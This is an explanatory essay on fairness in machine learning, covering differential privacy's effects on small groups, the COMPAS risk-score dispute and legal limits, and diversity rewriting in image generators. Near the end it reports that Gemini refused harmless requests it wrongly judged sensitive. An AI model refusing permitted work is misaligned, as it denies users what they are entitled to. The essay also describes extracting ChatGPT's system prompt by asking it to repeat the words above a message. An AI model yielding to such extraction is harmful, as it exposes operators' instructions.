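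Clipping limits how much one person's data can change the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Both steps interfere more with learning from rare examples, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They used images of handwritten digits and cut the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500, while keeping about 6,000 of each other digit.

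At the start of training without clipping or noise, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the eights and less than 3 for the common digits. If individual gradients had the same lengths as these averages, clipping them to a length of 1 would preserve more than a third of the length for a common digit but only a twelfth for an eight.

The noise then affects the eights more because there are so few of them. A batch of 256 images contains about 28 twos but only two or three eights. After clipping, the combined pull on the model is at most 28 from the twos and at most 2 or 3 from the eights. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, which is about 3% of the twos' maximum pull and about a third of the eights'.

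### The experiments of 2019

Ordinary training classified 97% of the eights correctly. Clipping alone or noise alone reduced this to 93%, but the two together reduced it to 77%, at an epsilon of 6.23. Accuracy on the twos fell only from 99% to 98%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that without clipping, the eights' long gradients could outweigh the noise, and that without noise, even short gradients could adjust parts of the model that the other digits didn't use. With both, the eights' short gradients were similar in size to the noise.

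Longer training did not close the accuracy gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised epsilon, weakening the privacy guarantee. Without privacy constraints, a developer could show the model each image of an eight twelve times, but under DP-SGD this would give the person who wrote it more influence than the noise can hide.

The researchers found similar effects in other tasks.

| Task | Larger group | Smaller group | Epsilon | Effect of private training |
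|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising gender in photos | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | Target below 10 | Accuracy fell more for darker-skinned faces |
| Judging whether a tweet is positive | 60,000 in Standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 | Almost no errors in the larger group, many more in the smaller |
| Classifying plants and animals | 20,574 birds | 1,119 ray-finned fish | 4.67 | Little change for large classes, much lower accuracy for small ones |

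Some of these tests were quite artificial. The darker-skinned faces came from a different photo collection, and the test set contained only about 80 of them. To make the tweet task easier, the researchers marked 90% of the tweets with an emoji that revealed both the answer and the dialect. The private model's errors therefore partly show that it failed to learn a rare emoji.

Factors other than group size also affected accuracy. Reptiles were fairly rare in the nature photos, but the private model recognised them well. In a test on Reddit posts, private training made next-word predictions worse for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words and better for those with very small vocabularies, because the model favoured very common words.

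*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) helps explain this by deriving an upper limit on a small network's error for each group. The part of the limit that comes from privacy noise is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data and to the strength of the features that identify it. It also rises when clipping shortens the group's gradients more. A private model can therefore be accurate on a small group with distinctive features. Private training can also work poorly for unusual members of a large group. Among handwritten digits, the private model mostly misread the badly written ones.

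Adding more unusual examples does not improve test accuracy under DP-SGD, according to a theoretical analysis in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026).

### A theorem about privacy and fairness

The experiments tested one training method, so a better method might avoid the problem. But Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) concluded in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that privacy sometimes prevents any method from achieving exactly equal error rates between groups, even with complete information about the population.

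Later papers state the theorem in terms of equal opportunity, a form of group fairness. In lending, equal opportunity means that among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan. According to the theorem, no method that satisfies both pure differential privacy and equal opportunity can be more accurate than a model that gives everyone the same answer.

Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the original proof. The proof depended on a dataset for which the model was supposed to be unfair, but the model turned out to be fair on it. Agarwal then proved a stronger version, which runs as follows for a bank whose training method is purely private and always produces a fair loan model:

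1. Changing one record can reduce a model's probability by at most a factor of e^ε, so it can never reduce it to zero. By changing one record after another, the bank could turn any dataset into any other. If the method might produce a certain model from one dataset, it might therefore produce that model from every dataset.
2. Every model the method might produce must then be fair in every possible population.
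3. Suppose one of these models rejects a minority applicant who earns 20,000 euros and accepts a majority applicant who earns 40,000. Imagine a population in which all minority applicants earn 20,000 and nearly all would repay, while all majority applicants earn 40,000 and hardly any would. The model rejects every reliable minority applicant and accepts every reliable majority applicant, so it is unfair in this population.
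4. The same argument excludes every model that ever gives two people different answers. The bank can only accept everyone or reject everyone.

If 80% of applicants repay, the bank can be right 80% of the time by accepting everyone, and no method that meets the theorem's conditions can do better.

These conditions are very strict. Delta must be zero, and the method must produce a fair model every time and work for any population, however unrealistic. Agarwal's version also covers approximate fairness. Tolerating a difference of a few percentage points between the groups does not help, because the difference in the imaginary population is 100 points.

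Relaxing the other conditions does help. Cummings and colleagues described a private method that is approximately fair with high probability. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2019) presented two algorithms that combine approximate differential privacy with equal error rates. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) points out that these algorithms do not contradict the theorem, because their delta is above zero. Even a tiny delta invalidates the first step of the proof, because an algorithm can then produce a model from one dataset that it could never produce from a neighbouring one.

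Watson reproduces an example by Pannekoek and Spigler, who trained networks on US census data to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a small delta, the private network was right 84.0% of the time, and the share of people it predicted to have a high income differed by 13.6 percentage points between the groups. When they also penalised this difference during training, it fell to 4.8 points and accuracy fell to 83.0%. Predicting a low income for everyone would have been right only about 75% of the time.

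The theorem doesn't explain the 2019 experiments, because DP-SGD uses a delta above zero and the proof doesn't depend on the size of the groups. Some of the difficulty may not come from privacy, since *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) shows that for certain populations, exact equal opportunity alone rules out useful accuracy.

*How unfair is private learning?* (2022) proves that when data contains many small subpopulations, a private method that is accurate overall must be less accurate for some groups than for others. However, the proof deals with datasets that grow without limit, so it doesn't show how large the difference would be at a particular hospital or bank.

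### Can pretraining and tuning remove the gap?

The most important reply to the 2019 experiments came from Google DeepMind. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) first trained a model on 14 million public images without privacy protection. The model therefore had much less to learn from noisy gradients when they fine-tuned it on private data with DP-SGD. They also used much larger batches than usual.

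The private data included two collections of chest X-rays, with 224,000 and 377,000 images. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with a condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| X-ray collection | Fine-tuned without privacy | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 89.97% | 89.24% | 86.34% |
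| MIMIC-CXR | 81.14% | 79.53% | 76.40% |

They compared subgroups by age, sex and race. Averaged over 20 training runs, the gaps between subgroups and the whole population were no larger with private training than without it. The same was true of models they trained from scratch on smaller datasets. Results varied more for small subgroups, and the researchers warn that a group may need a minimum size for the finding to hold. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the images used for pretraining.

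Pretraining may help less if the public images differ from the private ones. Xu and Chen pretrained a network on ordinary images of animals and vehicles, then fine-tuned it privately on rotated ones. Accuracy fell from 91% with no rotation to 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. They gave no figures for fine-tuning without privacy, so the rotation may account for part of the drop. The X-ray results also count against a general rule, since X-rays look very different from everyday photos. Still, people who rarely appear in public data may benefit less from pretraining. More than 45% of the images in ImageNet, a popular collection, come from the United States, and 3% come from China and India together.

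A second reply was that the earlier experiments had used poor settings. Researchers had often chosen the learning rate, batch size and length of training for an ordinary model and reused them for the private one. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues reported that private training need not widen the gaps if developers tune these settings for it.

In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this claim on six datasets with an epsilon of 5. Tuning improved overall accuracy on all six, but its effect on the accuracy gap between groups varied.

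| Task | Groups compared | Did private training widen the gap? | Did tuning narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | Women and men | Yes | Partly |
| Predicting bar exam results | Women and men | No | Yes |
| Predicting re-arrest | Women and men | Yes | Yes, to the non-private level |
| Predicting employment | People with and without vision difficulty | No | No |
| Recognising gender in photos | People with and without glasses | Yes | No |
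| Reading handwritten digits | Twos and eights | Yes | No |

The results also depended on the measure. In the employment task, private training widened the gap in AUC but not in accuracy, and in the income task it did the opposite. This weakens both replies, because de Oliveira and colleagues and the DeepMind researchers relied on AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss more illness in one once a hospital sets a single threshold for treatment.

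Tuning also weakens privacy, since every trial uses the private data. Demelius and colleagues tried up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset and did not count these trials towards their epsilon. They cite tests suggesting that the extra leakage is small in practice. They also tried a version of DP-SGD that shrinks all gradients by the same factor instead of clipping only the long ones. With tuning, this version narrowed the accuracy gap further on two of the six datasets.

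### Stereotypes in a private language model

Evidence on language models is newer and mostly concerns stereotypes. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) tested VaultGemma, a Google model with one billion parameters and an epsilon of 2. They said it was the only publicly available large language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. They gave VaultGemma and two ordinary Gemma models pairs of similar sentences and measured how often each model assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. A neutral model would do so 50% of the time.

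| Test | VaultGemma (private) | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Gemma 2, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine kinds of stereotype (CrowS-Pairs) | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| Gender and jobs, where grammar doesn't settle the answer | 50.3% | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| Gender and jobs, where grammar settles the answer | 61.6% | 61.4% | 61.9% |

Private training may have weakened stereotypes because the model memorised fewer common pairings of groups and traits. The effect was less clear when the models wrote their own text. On one set of prompts, the average difference in how favourably VaultGemma described men and women was 0.75 percentage points, compared with 5.36 and 3.98 for the other models. On another set, VaultGemma's difference was 2.35 points, larger than the other models' 0.90 and 1.96. Tests with multiple-choice questions and tables of personal data revealed little, because the models' answers were often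 close to guesswork.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of privacy, because one of the ordinary models belongs to a newer family and the other is twice as large. A model with weaker stereotypes may still serve a small group badly, for example by misunderstanding its dialect, but Tenorio and colleagues did not test this. They also cite a 2024 study in which private fine-tuning made stereotypes stronger, because the model learned less from the rarer examples that contradicted them.

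### Which part of the conflict is strict

A bank can avoid the strict conflict in the theorem by accepting a tiny delta or a small risk of an unfair model. Another strict limit is harder to avoid: if one record can change the probability of a result by at most a factor of e^ε, five records can change it by at most a factor of e^(5ε).

Suppose a hospital has data on only five patients with a rare condition and trains a model with pure differential privacy and an epsilon of 0.1. Together, the five records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. If a model trained without them would recommend the right treatment for such patients 20% of the time, including them can raise this to at most 33% under any training method with this privacy guarantee. With 50 such patients, the factor is about 148, and the limit no longer matters.

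The hospital can still improve the 20% with knowledge from outside its private data, which is why pretraining helps. For groups that are not tiny, most of the conflict is practical, because the accuracy gap depends on the amount of data, the training method and epsilon, all of which the developer can influence. In the EU, checking whether a gap remains may mean using sensitive data under Article 4a.

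Raising epsilon would give small groups more accurate results, but their members may also need the protection most. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports an audit with coloured digits, in which most even digits were red and most odd digits blue. The audit measured how much a model revealed about whether a particular image was in its training data, expressed as the smallest epsilon consistent with the leak. This epsilon was 0.043 for an image with the usual colour and 1.145 for one with the rarer colour. A filter that removed heavily memorised images from training removed more of the rare ones, and the model's accuracy fell further for that group.

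## A criminal risk score and two meanings of equal treatment

More data can narrow the accuracy gaps that private training leaves between groups, but it would not have settled the dispute over COMPAS. American courts use this program to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016, journalists reported that its mistakes harmed Black defendants much more than white ones. The developer replied that a high score meant about the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Both statements were true, and researchers soon proved that no score that made mistakes could have satisfied both sides.

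### Two readings of the same records

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, calculated the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. None of the questions was about race. Scores of 1 to 4 counted as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request. It matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table's counts come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, where "higher risk" means a medium or high score.

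| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Predictive value: share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

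ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two error rates, while Northpointe pointed to the predictive values, which are nearly equal. Both calculations include the 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk but who did not reoffend. They make up 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, but only 37% of the Black defendants rated higher risk. Among white defendants rated higher risk, 41% did not reoffend.

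The scores were slightly lenient towards Black defendants by Northpointe's standard. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 29% of white defendants.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Among people with less than two years of follow-up, ProPublica kept those who had already reoffended and left out the rest. Correcting this lowers the predictive values but hardly changes the error rates, because the false positive rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the false negative rate only among people who did.

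A deeper problem is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 60% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and the police catch 80% of them in one and 50% in the other. The records would show base rates of 48% and 30%, although people reoffended at the same rate in both. Nobody knows how much of the gap between 51% and 39% in Broward County comes from policing.

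ProPublica reported that Northpointe kept its exact calculations secret. The journalists could still measure the system's errors because Florida makes each person's score and later arrests public. They used the records of thousands of named people, many of whom had not yet been convicted. Publishing the formula would have helped defendants challenge their own scores, but it would not have ended the dispute, which depends only on the results.

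### Why equally reliable scores make unequal errors

Chouldechova showed how the four measures in the table are related. For a group of N people, p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the predictive value.

1. Of the pN people who reoffend, the program correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR).
2. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people by mistake. If the predictive value is 60%, for example, there are 40 mistakes for every 60 correct flags.
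3. The mistakes fall on the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Dividing the number of mistakes by the number of these people gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose the program has a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If 500 people in the first group reoffend, the program correctly flags 300 of them and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 40%. If 300 people in the second group reoffend, it correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 17%. The rate is higher in the first group because more people are wrongly flagged and fewer people don't reoffend.

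Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel theorem for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

- **Calibration:** of the people in each group with a score of 70%, for example, 70% reoffend.
- **Balance for reoffenders:** people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for everyone else:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

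Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If half of a group reoffends and the reoffenders average 60%, the rest must average 40% to bring the overall average to 50%. In a group with a base rate of 30% whose reoffenders also average 60%, the rest must average about 17%. A score can therefore meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or if it predicts perfectly, giving every reoffender 100% and everyone else 0%.

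Human judges who estimate risk face the same limit, since the theorem does not depend on how the score is produced. The conflict is strict, but it is smaller when predictions are better. With a predictive value of 90% and a false negative rate of 10%, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and 4% instead of 40% and 17%. COMPAS was much less accurate than this, classifying 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants correctly.

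Northpointe designed the score and the county decided to use it, but the errors affected the defendants. Chouldechova calculated how the errors would change time served if a higher-risk rating always led to a longer sentence. If each such rating added ten months, Black defendants who never reoffend would serve 2.1 months more on average than white defendants who never reoffend, because their false positive rate is 21 percentage points higher. Differences in criminal history explain only part of this gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

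The effect would reverse if a high score led to help, such as drug treatment. White reoffenders would then go without that help more often, because COMPAS rated nearly half of them as low risk.

### What it takes to equalise the errors

One way to equalise the false positive rates is to keep the predictive values equal and flag fewer Black defendants. According to Chouldechova, the false negative rate for Black defendants would then have to rise from 28% to about 70%. She thought it might sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, for example by giving each group its own cut-off.

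Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied decisions to detain people before trial. They assumed a court weighs the violent crimes it prevents against the downsides of detaining people. If detaining five people is worth it to prevent one violent crime, the court should detain everyone whose risk is above 20%, whatever their race. A single cut-off therefore gives the best result by the court's own measure. If the court also wants equal false positive rates across races, it generally does best with a different cut-off for each race.

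An invented example shows what changes. Suppose a score sorts people into three risk levels and is equally reliable in both groups.

| Chance of reoffending | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 600 |
| 50% | 400 | 300 |
| 80% | 300 | 100 |

The base rate is 50% in group A and 35% in group B. If the court detains everyone with a risk of 50% or more, the false positive rate is 52% in group A and 26% in group B. To bring group A down to 26%, the court could detain all 300 of its people at the highest level but only 140 of the 400 at the middle level. (With a finer score, it could raise the cut-off instead of choosing among people with the same score.)

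The court would then wrongly detain 130 fewer people from group A, and release 130 more who go on to reoffend. It would also treat people with the same risk differently. Someone with a 50% risk would certainly go to jail if they were in group B, but would have a 35% chance of going to jail if they were in group A.

Inclusion and equal treatment conflict here because separate cut-offs spread the mistakes more evenly, but only a single cut-off applies the same rule to everyone. A defender of separate cut-offs can reply that the single rule is only as fair as the arrest records behind it. If the police watch group A more closely, two people with the same score may not pose the same risk. But to choose the right correction, a court would need to know how large this distortion is, and it can't learn that from error rates based on the same arrests.

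Separate cut-offs also affect privacy. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) explains that the standard method for equalising error rates assumes that each person's group is known. Testing a system for bias requires group data about a sample of people, whereas separate cut-offs require it for everyone at the moment of decision. If a person's group is recorded wrongly, the court applies the wrong cut-off. A developer can avoid needing race at the moment of decision by using it only in training, to penalise the model for unequal results. However, the model may then equalise results through proxies such as postcodes, which also changes the scores of other people who live in the same places.

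### Is near-equality good enough?

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that hardly anyone needs exactly equal rates. They drew 32 combinations of a prediction task and a trait such as sex or race from five real datasets, which covered Ukrainian and Portuguese school results, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and an American population survey. In 29 of the combinations, they could select a list of people for which the false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values were all nearly equal between groups.

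This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the program that selected the lists had access to the true outcomes. The experiment shows that fair selections exist, not that a model could find them in advance. It also counted a combination as a success if a list worked at even one length. In the diabetes data, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, only lists covering 5% to 10% of the patients worked, which would not help a hospital that wanted to treat half of them.

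Bell and colleagues also derived a formula for the share of all conceivable pairs of error rates that would keep both error rates and overall accuracy within a tolerance γ between two groups. If the groups' base rates differ by d, the share is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and base rates 20 points apart, it is 75%. But this share includes useless models, such as tossing a coin for each person, which produces error rates of 50% and an accuracy of 50% in every group.

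The objection has force for COMPAS, where the base rates differed by 12 points. If the figures for white defendants stayed the same, with a predictive value of 59%, a false negative rate of 48% and a false positive rate of 23%, then by Chouldechova's equation the figures for Black defendants could be 64%, 53% and 28%. No measure would differ by more than about 5 points between the groups. COMPAS would wrongly rate about 300 fewer Black defendants as higher risk, but would give a low rating to about 470 more who reoffended.

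This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that nearly equal measures require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, because base rates 12 points apart can count as "nearly equal" if the measures are allowed to differ by 5 points. The equation also doesn't guarantee that the COMPAS scores are good enough to reach these figures. If they are, the county would probably do so by raising the cut-off for Black defendants only. Accepting near-equality therefore weakens the mathematical conflict but doesn't resolve the objection to separate rules.

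In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) adjust a finished model's outputs to bring three fairness measures as close to equality as possible, and report only a small loss of performance.

### Keeping several measures, or tracing the causes

In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) argue that developers should keep fairness measures that contradict each other instead of choosing one. They cite Bell and colleagues in support, though they wrongly credit that work with 18 datasets. They think each measure represents what some people mean by fairness, and that several measures together describe fairness better than one. They also expect that a model trained to satisfy conflicting goals will rely less on shortcuts and work better on new data.

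The first two arguments fit COMPAS well. If the county had published both the error rates and the predictive values from the start, the public could have argued about priorities instead of whose figures were right. But a judge still has to release or detain each defendant, and a list of conflicting measures doesn't determine where to put the cut-off. The evidence for better performance is limited. One of the main examples is a model trained to label objects in photos and estimate their distance at the same time, which improved slightly at both. Those goals compete during training, but no theorem prevents a model from achieving both.

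A third proposal is to ask why the groups' results differ. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that models of cause and effect can show which differences a system should ignore and which it should keep. They simulated 6,000 hospital patients and predicted who would need to return within 30 days. Age affected the outcome through laboratory results, which they treated as a legitimate cause, and through insurance type, which they treated as an unfair proxy. A model that used only the legitimate causes scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A second model, built with only partial knowledge of the causes, did best at a hospital that was not in its training data.

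The simulation made this success likely. The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the causal rules themselves and gave them to the winning model, and that they measured explainability as reliance on the causes they had called legitimate. They also accept that people who agree on the causes may still disagree about whether it is fair to use them.

Black defendants scored by COMPAS may have more earlier arrests, and earlier arrests predict new ones. Someone who thinks the arrests reflect behaviour will want the score to use them, while someone who thinks they reflect policing will not. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) turned such choices into a formal rule and applied it to the COMPAS data. Under this rule, someone decides whether each path from race to the score is acceptable. An acceptable path should affect the prediction exactly as much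 as it affects the real outcome, and an unacceptable one should have no effect on the prediction. If every path is acceptable, the result is equal predictive value. If none is, the program rates the same share of each group as higher risk, which researchers call statistical parity.

Their method makes the value judgement explicit and allows positions between the two extremes. However, it reconciles equal predictive value with statistical parity, not with the equal error rates that ProPublica wanted. Chouldechova's equation still applies to any score the method produces.

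*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) is more sceptical of formal definitions of fairness. It divides them into those that limit unequal results and those that limit the influence of traits such as race, and finds that both kinds typically lead to policies that are worse than some alternative on every goal that matters to the decision-maker. On this view, a county should first decide how much it cares about crime, detention and racial disparities, then look for the policy that best serves those aims. The county would have to state openly how many extra detentions it would accept to prevent a crime, though the conflict would remain.

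### What the law allows in the United States

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more. An employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that the business needs it. Plečko and Bareinboim note that this "business necessity" defence is why the law doesn't ban every factor that correlates with race.

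Using separate cut-offs by race is disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests. Courts and other public bodies must follow the equal protection clause of the Constitution, which permits racial classifications only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A county that raised the COMPAS cut-off for Black defendants would very probably lose in court.

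Judges have been more willing to accept different rules by sex than by race. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it, so the high-risk label overstated women's risk. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed COMPAS to take a defendant's sex into account because this made the scores more accurate. Doing so also made the ratings closer in meaning for men and women, whereas separate cut-offs by race would make their meaning differ more between racial groups.

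Unequal results alone rarely violate the Constitution, because the Supreme Court has required proof of intent to discriminate since *Washington v. Davis* in 1976. Other laws, in areas such as hiring and housing, can prohibit unequal results, known as disparate impact, without that proof. The Justice Department had a regulation against disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which applied to courts and police forces that received federal money. After a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, only the government could enforce it, not the people affected.

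On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to start repealing them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints that relied on disparate impact by the end of September. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its Title VI disparate-impact regulation.

Defendants in a county like Broward have hardly any federal remedy for unequal error rates unless they can prove intentional discrimination. Job applicants are in a stronger position because Congress wrote the ban on disparate impact in hiring into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and a president cannot repeal it. They can still sue, but they have to pay for the statistical evidence themselves if the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won't investigate.

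### What the law allows in the European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule discriminates indirectly if it puts people of a certain ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Nobody has to prove intent. The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in the DUO case.

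The directive generally bans direct discrimination, such as a separate cut-off for an ethnic group, but it lets member states take "positive action" to compensate for disadvantages. The Court of Justice has interpreted similar exceptions for women narrowly. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a preference that left room to consider each candidate individually. A fixed cut-off for each group looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*. Accurate statistics may not justify such a rule either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on risk data.

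The directive covers areas such as work, education and services, but not criminal trials. The AI Act fills part of this gap. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. A score like COMPAS, which also uses criminal history and supports a judge's decision, might fall outside the ban but would count as high-risk, and its data would have to be examined for bias, just as a hiring tool's would.

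Article 4a would let the provider use ethnic data, under strict conditions, to measure the error rates. It is poorly suited to separate cut-offs for each ethnic group, because it requires the provider to delete the data once the bias is corrected, while a court using those cut-offs would need to know every new defendant's ethnic origin. An EU court could therefore learn that a score's error rates differ between groups and still have no lawful way to equalise them with separate cut-offs. It could instead make the consequences of a high score less severe for everyone, for instance by replacing detention with supervision. This would reduce the harm of each false positive without the court needing to know anyone's ethnicity.

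## Image generators told to show diverse people

The COMPAS dispute concerned how a system should treat racial groups when it judges people. In February 2024, a similar question arose about generated images of people. When users asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of Vikings and Nazi-era German soldiers, some of the people it drew were Black. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini also seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people.

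The images spread widely online, and Google paused the drawing of people on Thursday 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The feature was about three weeks old. The next day, Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave the company's account. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Two things then went wrong:

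- The tuning did not allow for requests where a range of people was clearly wrong.
- Over time, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, denied that the company wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group. He said a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have produced one. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". He promised better testing before launches.

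### The skew that developers wanted to correct

When a request doesn't describe a person, an image model fills in the details from patterns in its training pictures. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image models anyone can download. They generated 8,000 images by requesting 20 occupations in five neutral wordings, such as "a photo of a nurse". They used a program to classify the people as men or women, then compared the results with official US workforce figures.

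| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Women in the images, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 48% | 1–18% |
| Programmer | 22% | 0–3% |
| Pilot | 9% | 2–20% |
| Teacher | 74% | 17–55% |
| Librarian | 84% | 21–67% |
| Hair stylist | 92% | 30–48% |

Women make up about 50% of the workforce on average across the 20 occupations, but they appeared in only 24% of the images. Even in the ten occupations the researchers classed as historically female, 58% of the images showed men. The newest version came closest to the workforce figures, and the version before it was the furthest from them. The share of people who looked white rose from 57% in the oldest version to 62% in the newest.

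The measurements are rough. One of the researchers checked the program's classification on just 50 images and agreed with 48. "Scientist" also covers very different fields, but the models drew a smaller share of women than even physics has (about 20%). More importantly, the study did not examine the training pictures, so it cannot show whether the models exaggerated a skew in those pictures or copied one that was already larger than in the workforce.

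Developers can also skew a model's images by accident. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the company's filters for sexual content had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made its models less likely to draw them. OpenAI loosened the broadest filters for DALL·E 3. Without further adjustment, that model tended to draw people who were white, young and female.

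The direction of the gender skew depends on the model. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six downloadable models and found that all six drew every nurse as a woman and most surgeons as men, but one also drew women in most other roles. An instruction to add more women would correct the skew in some models and worsen it in others.

### How a system adds diversity to a request

In July 2022, OpenAI began adjusting requests to DALL·E 2 that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's tests, users were 12 times as likely after the change to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

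DALL·E 3 relied on a language model to make the change:

1. A user asks ChatGPT for "a portrait of a veterinarian".
2. ChatGPT rewrites the request as a longer description. Its standing instructions, known as a system prompt, tell it to add details such as gender and ethnicity if the user has left them out.
3. DALL·E 3 draws the longer description.

This is much cheaper than retraining the image model, but the model stays skewed. OpenAI also tried sending the text through a second language model, which raised the score for following OpenAI's guidelines from 64 to 77. The company launched without this step, partly because it would have slowed the system down.

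In December 2023, the ethicist Derek Leben got ChatGPT to reveal its instructions by asking it to repeat all the words above his message. Conitzer and Leben published the result. One rule required ChatGPT to specify a gender and a descent for each person in an image, and to use all descents with "EQUAL probability". The examples of descent were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White, so the list included white people twice.

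Suppose a user asks for four German soldiers in 1943, and the system picks each soldier's descent at random from those six. Each soldier has a one in three chance of being white, so the chance that all four are white is (1/3)⁴, or about 1%. The request doesn't mention ethnicity, so a rule based only on missing details applies to it just as it would to a request for four people at a bus stop. ChatGPT's rule also required choices "grounded in reality", but it didn't specify what to do when equal probabilities would be unrealistic. Raghavan did not publish Gemini's instructions, but Gemini's first fault is what one would expect from a rule of this kind.

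Deciding whom to depict is difficult even when a request has no historical setting. Conitzer and Leben consider 100 pictures of American doctors. Black Americans are about 14% of the population but 6% of doctors, so the pictures could reflect either share.

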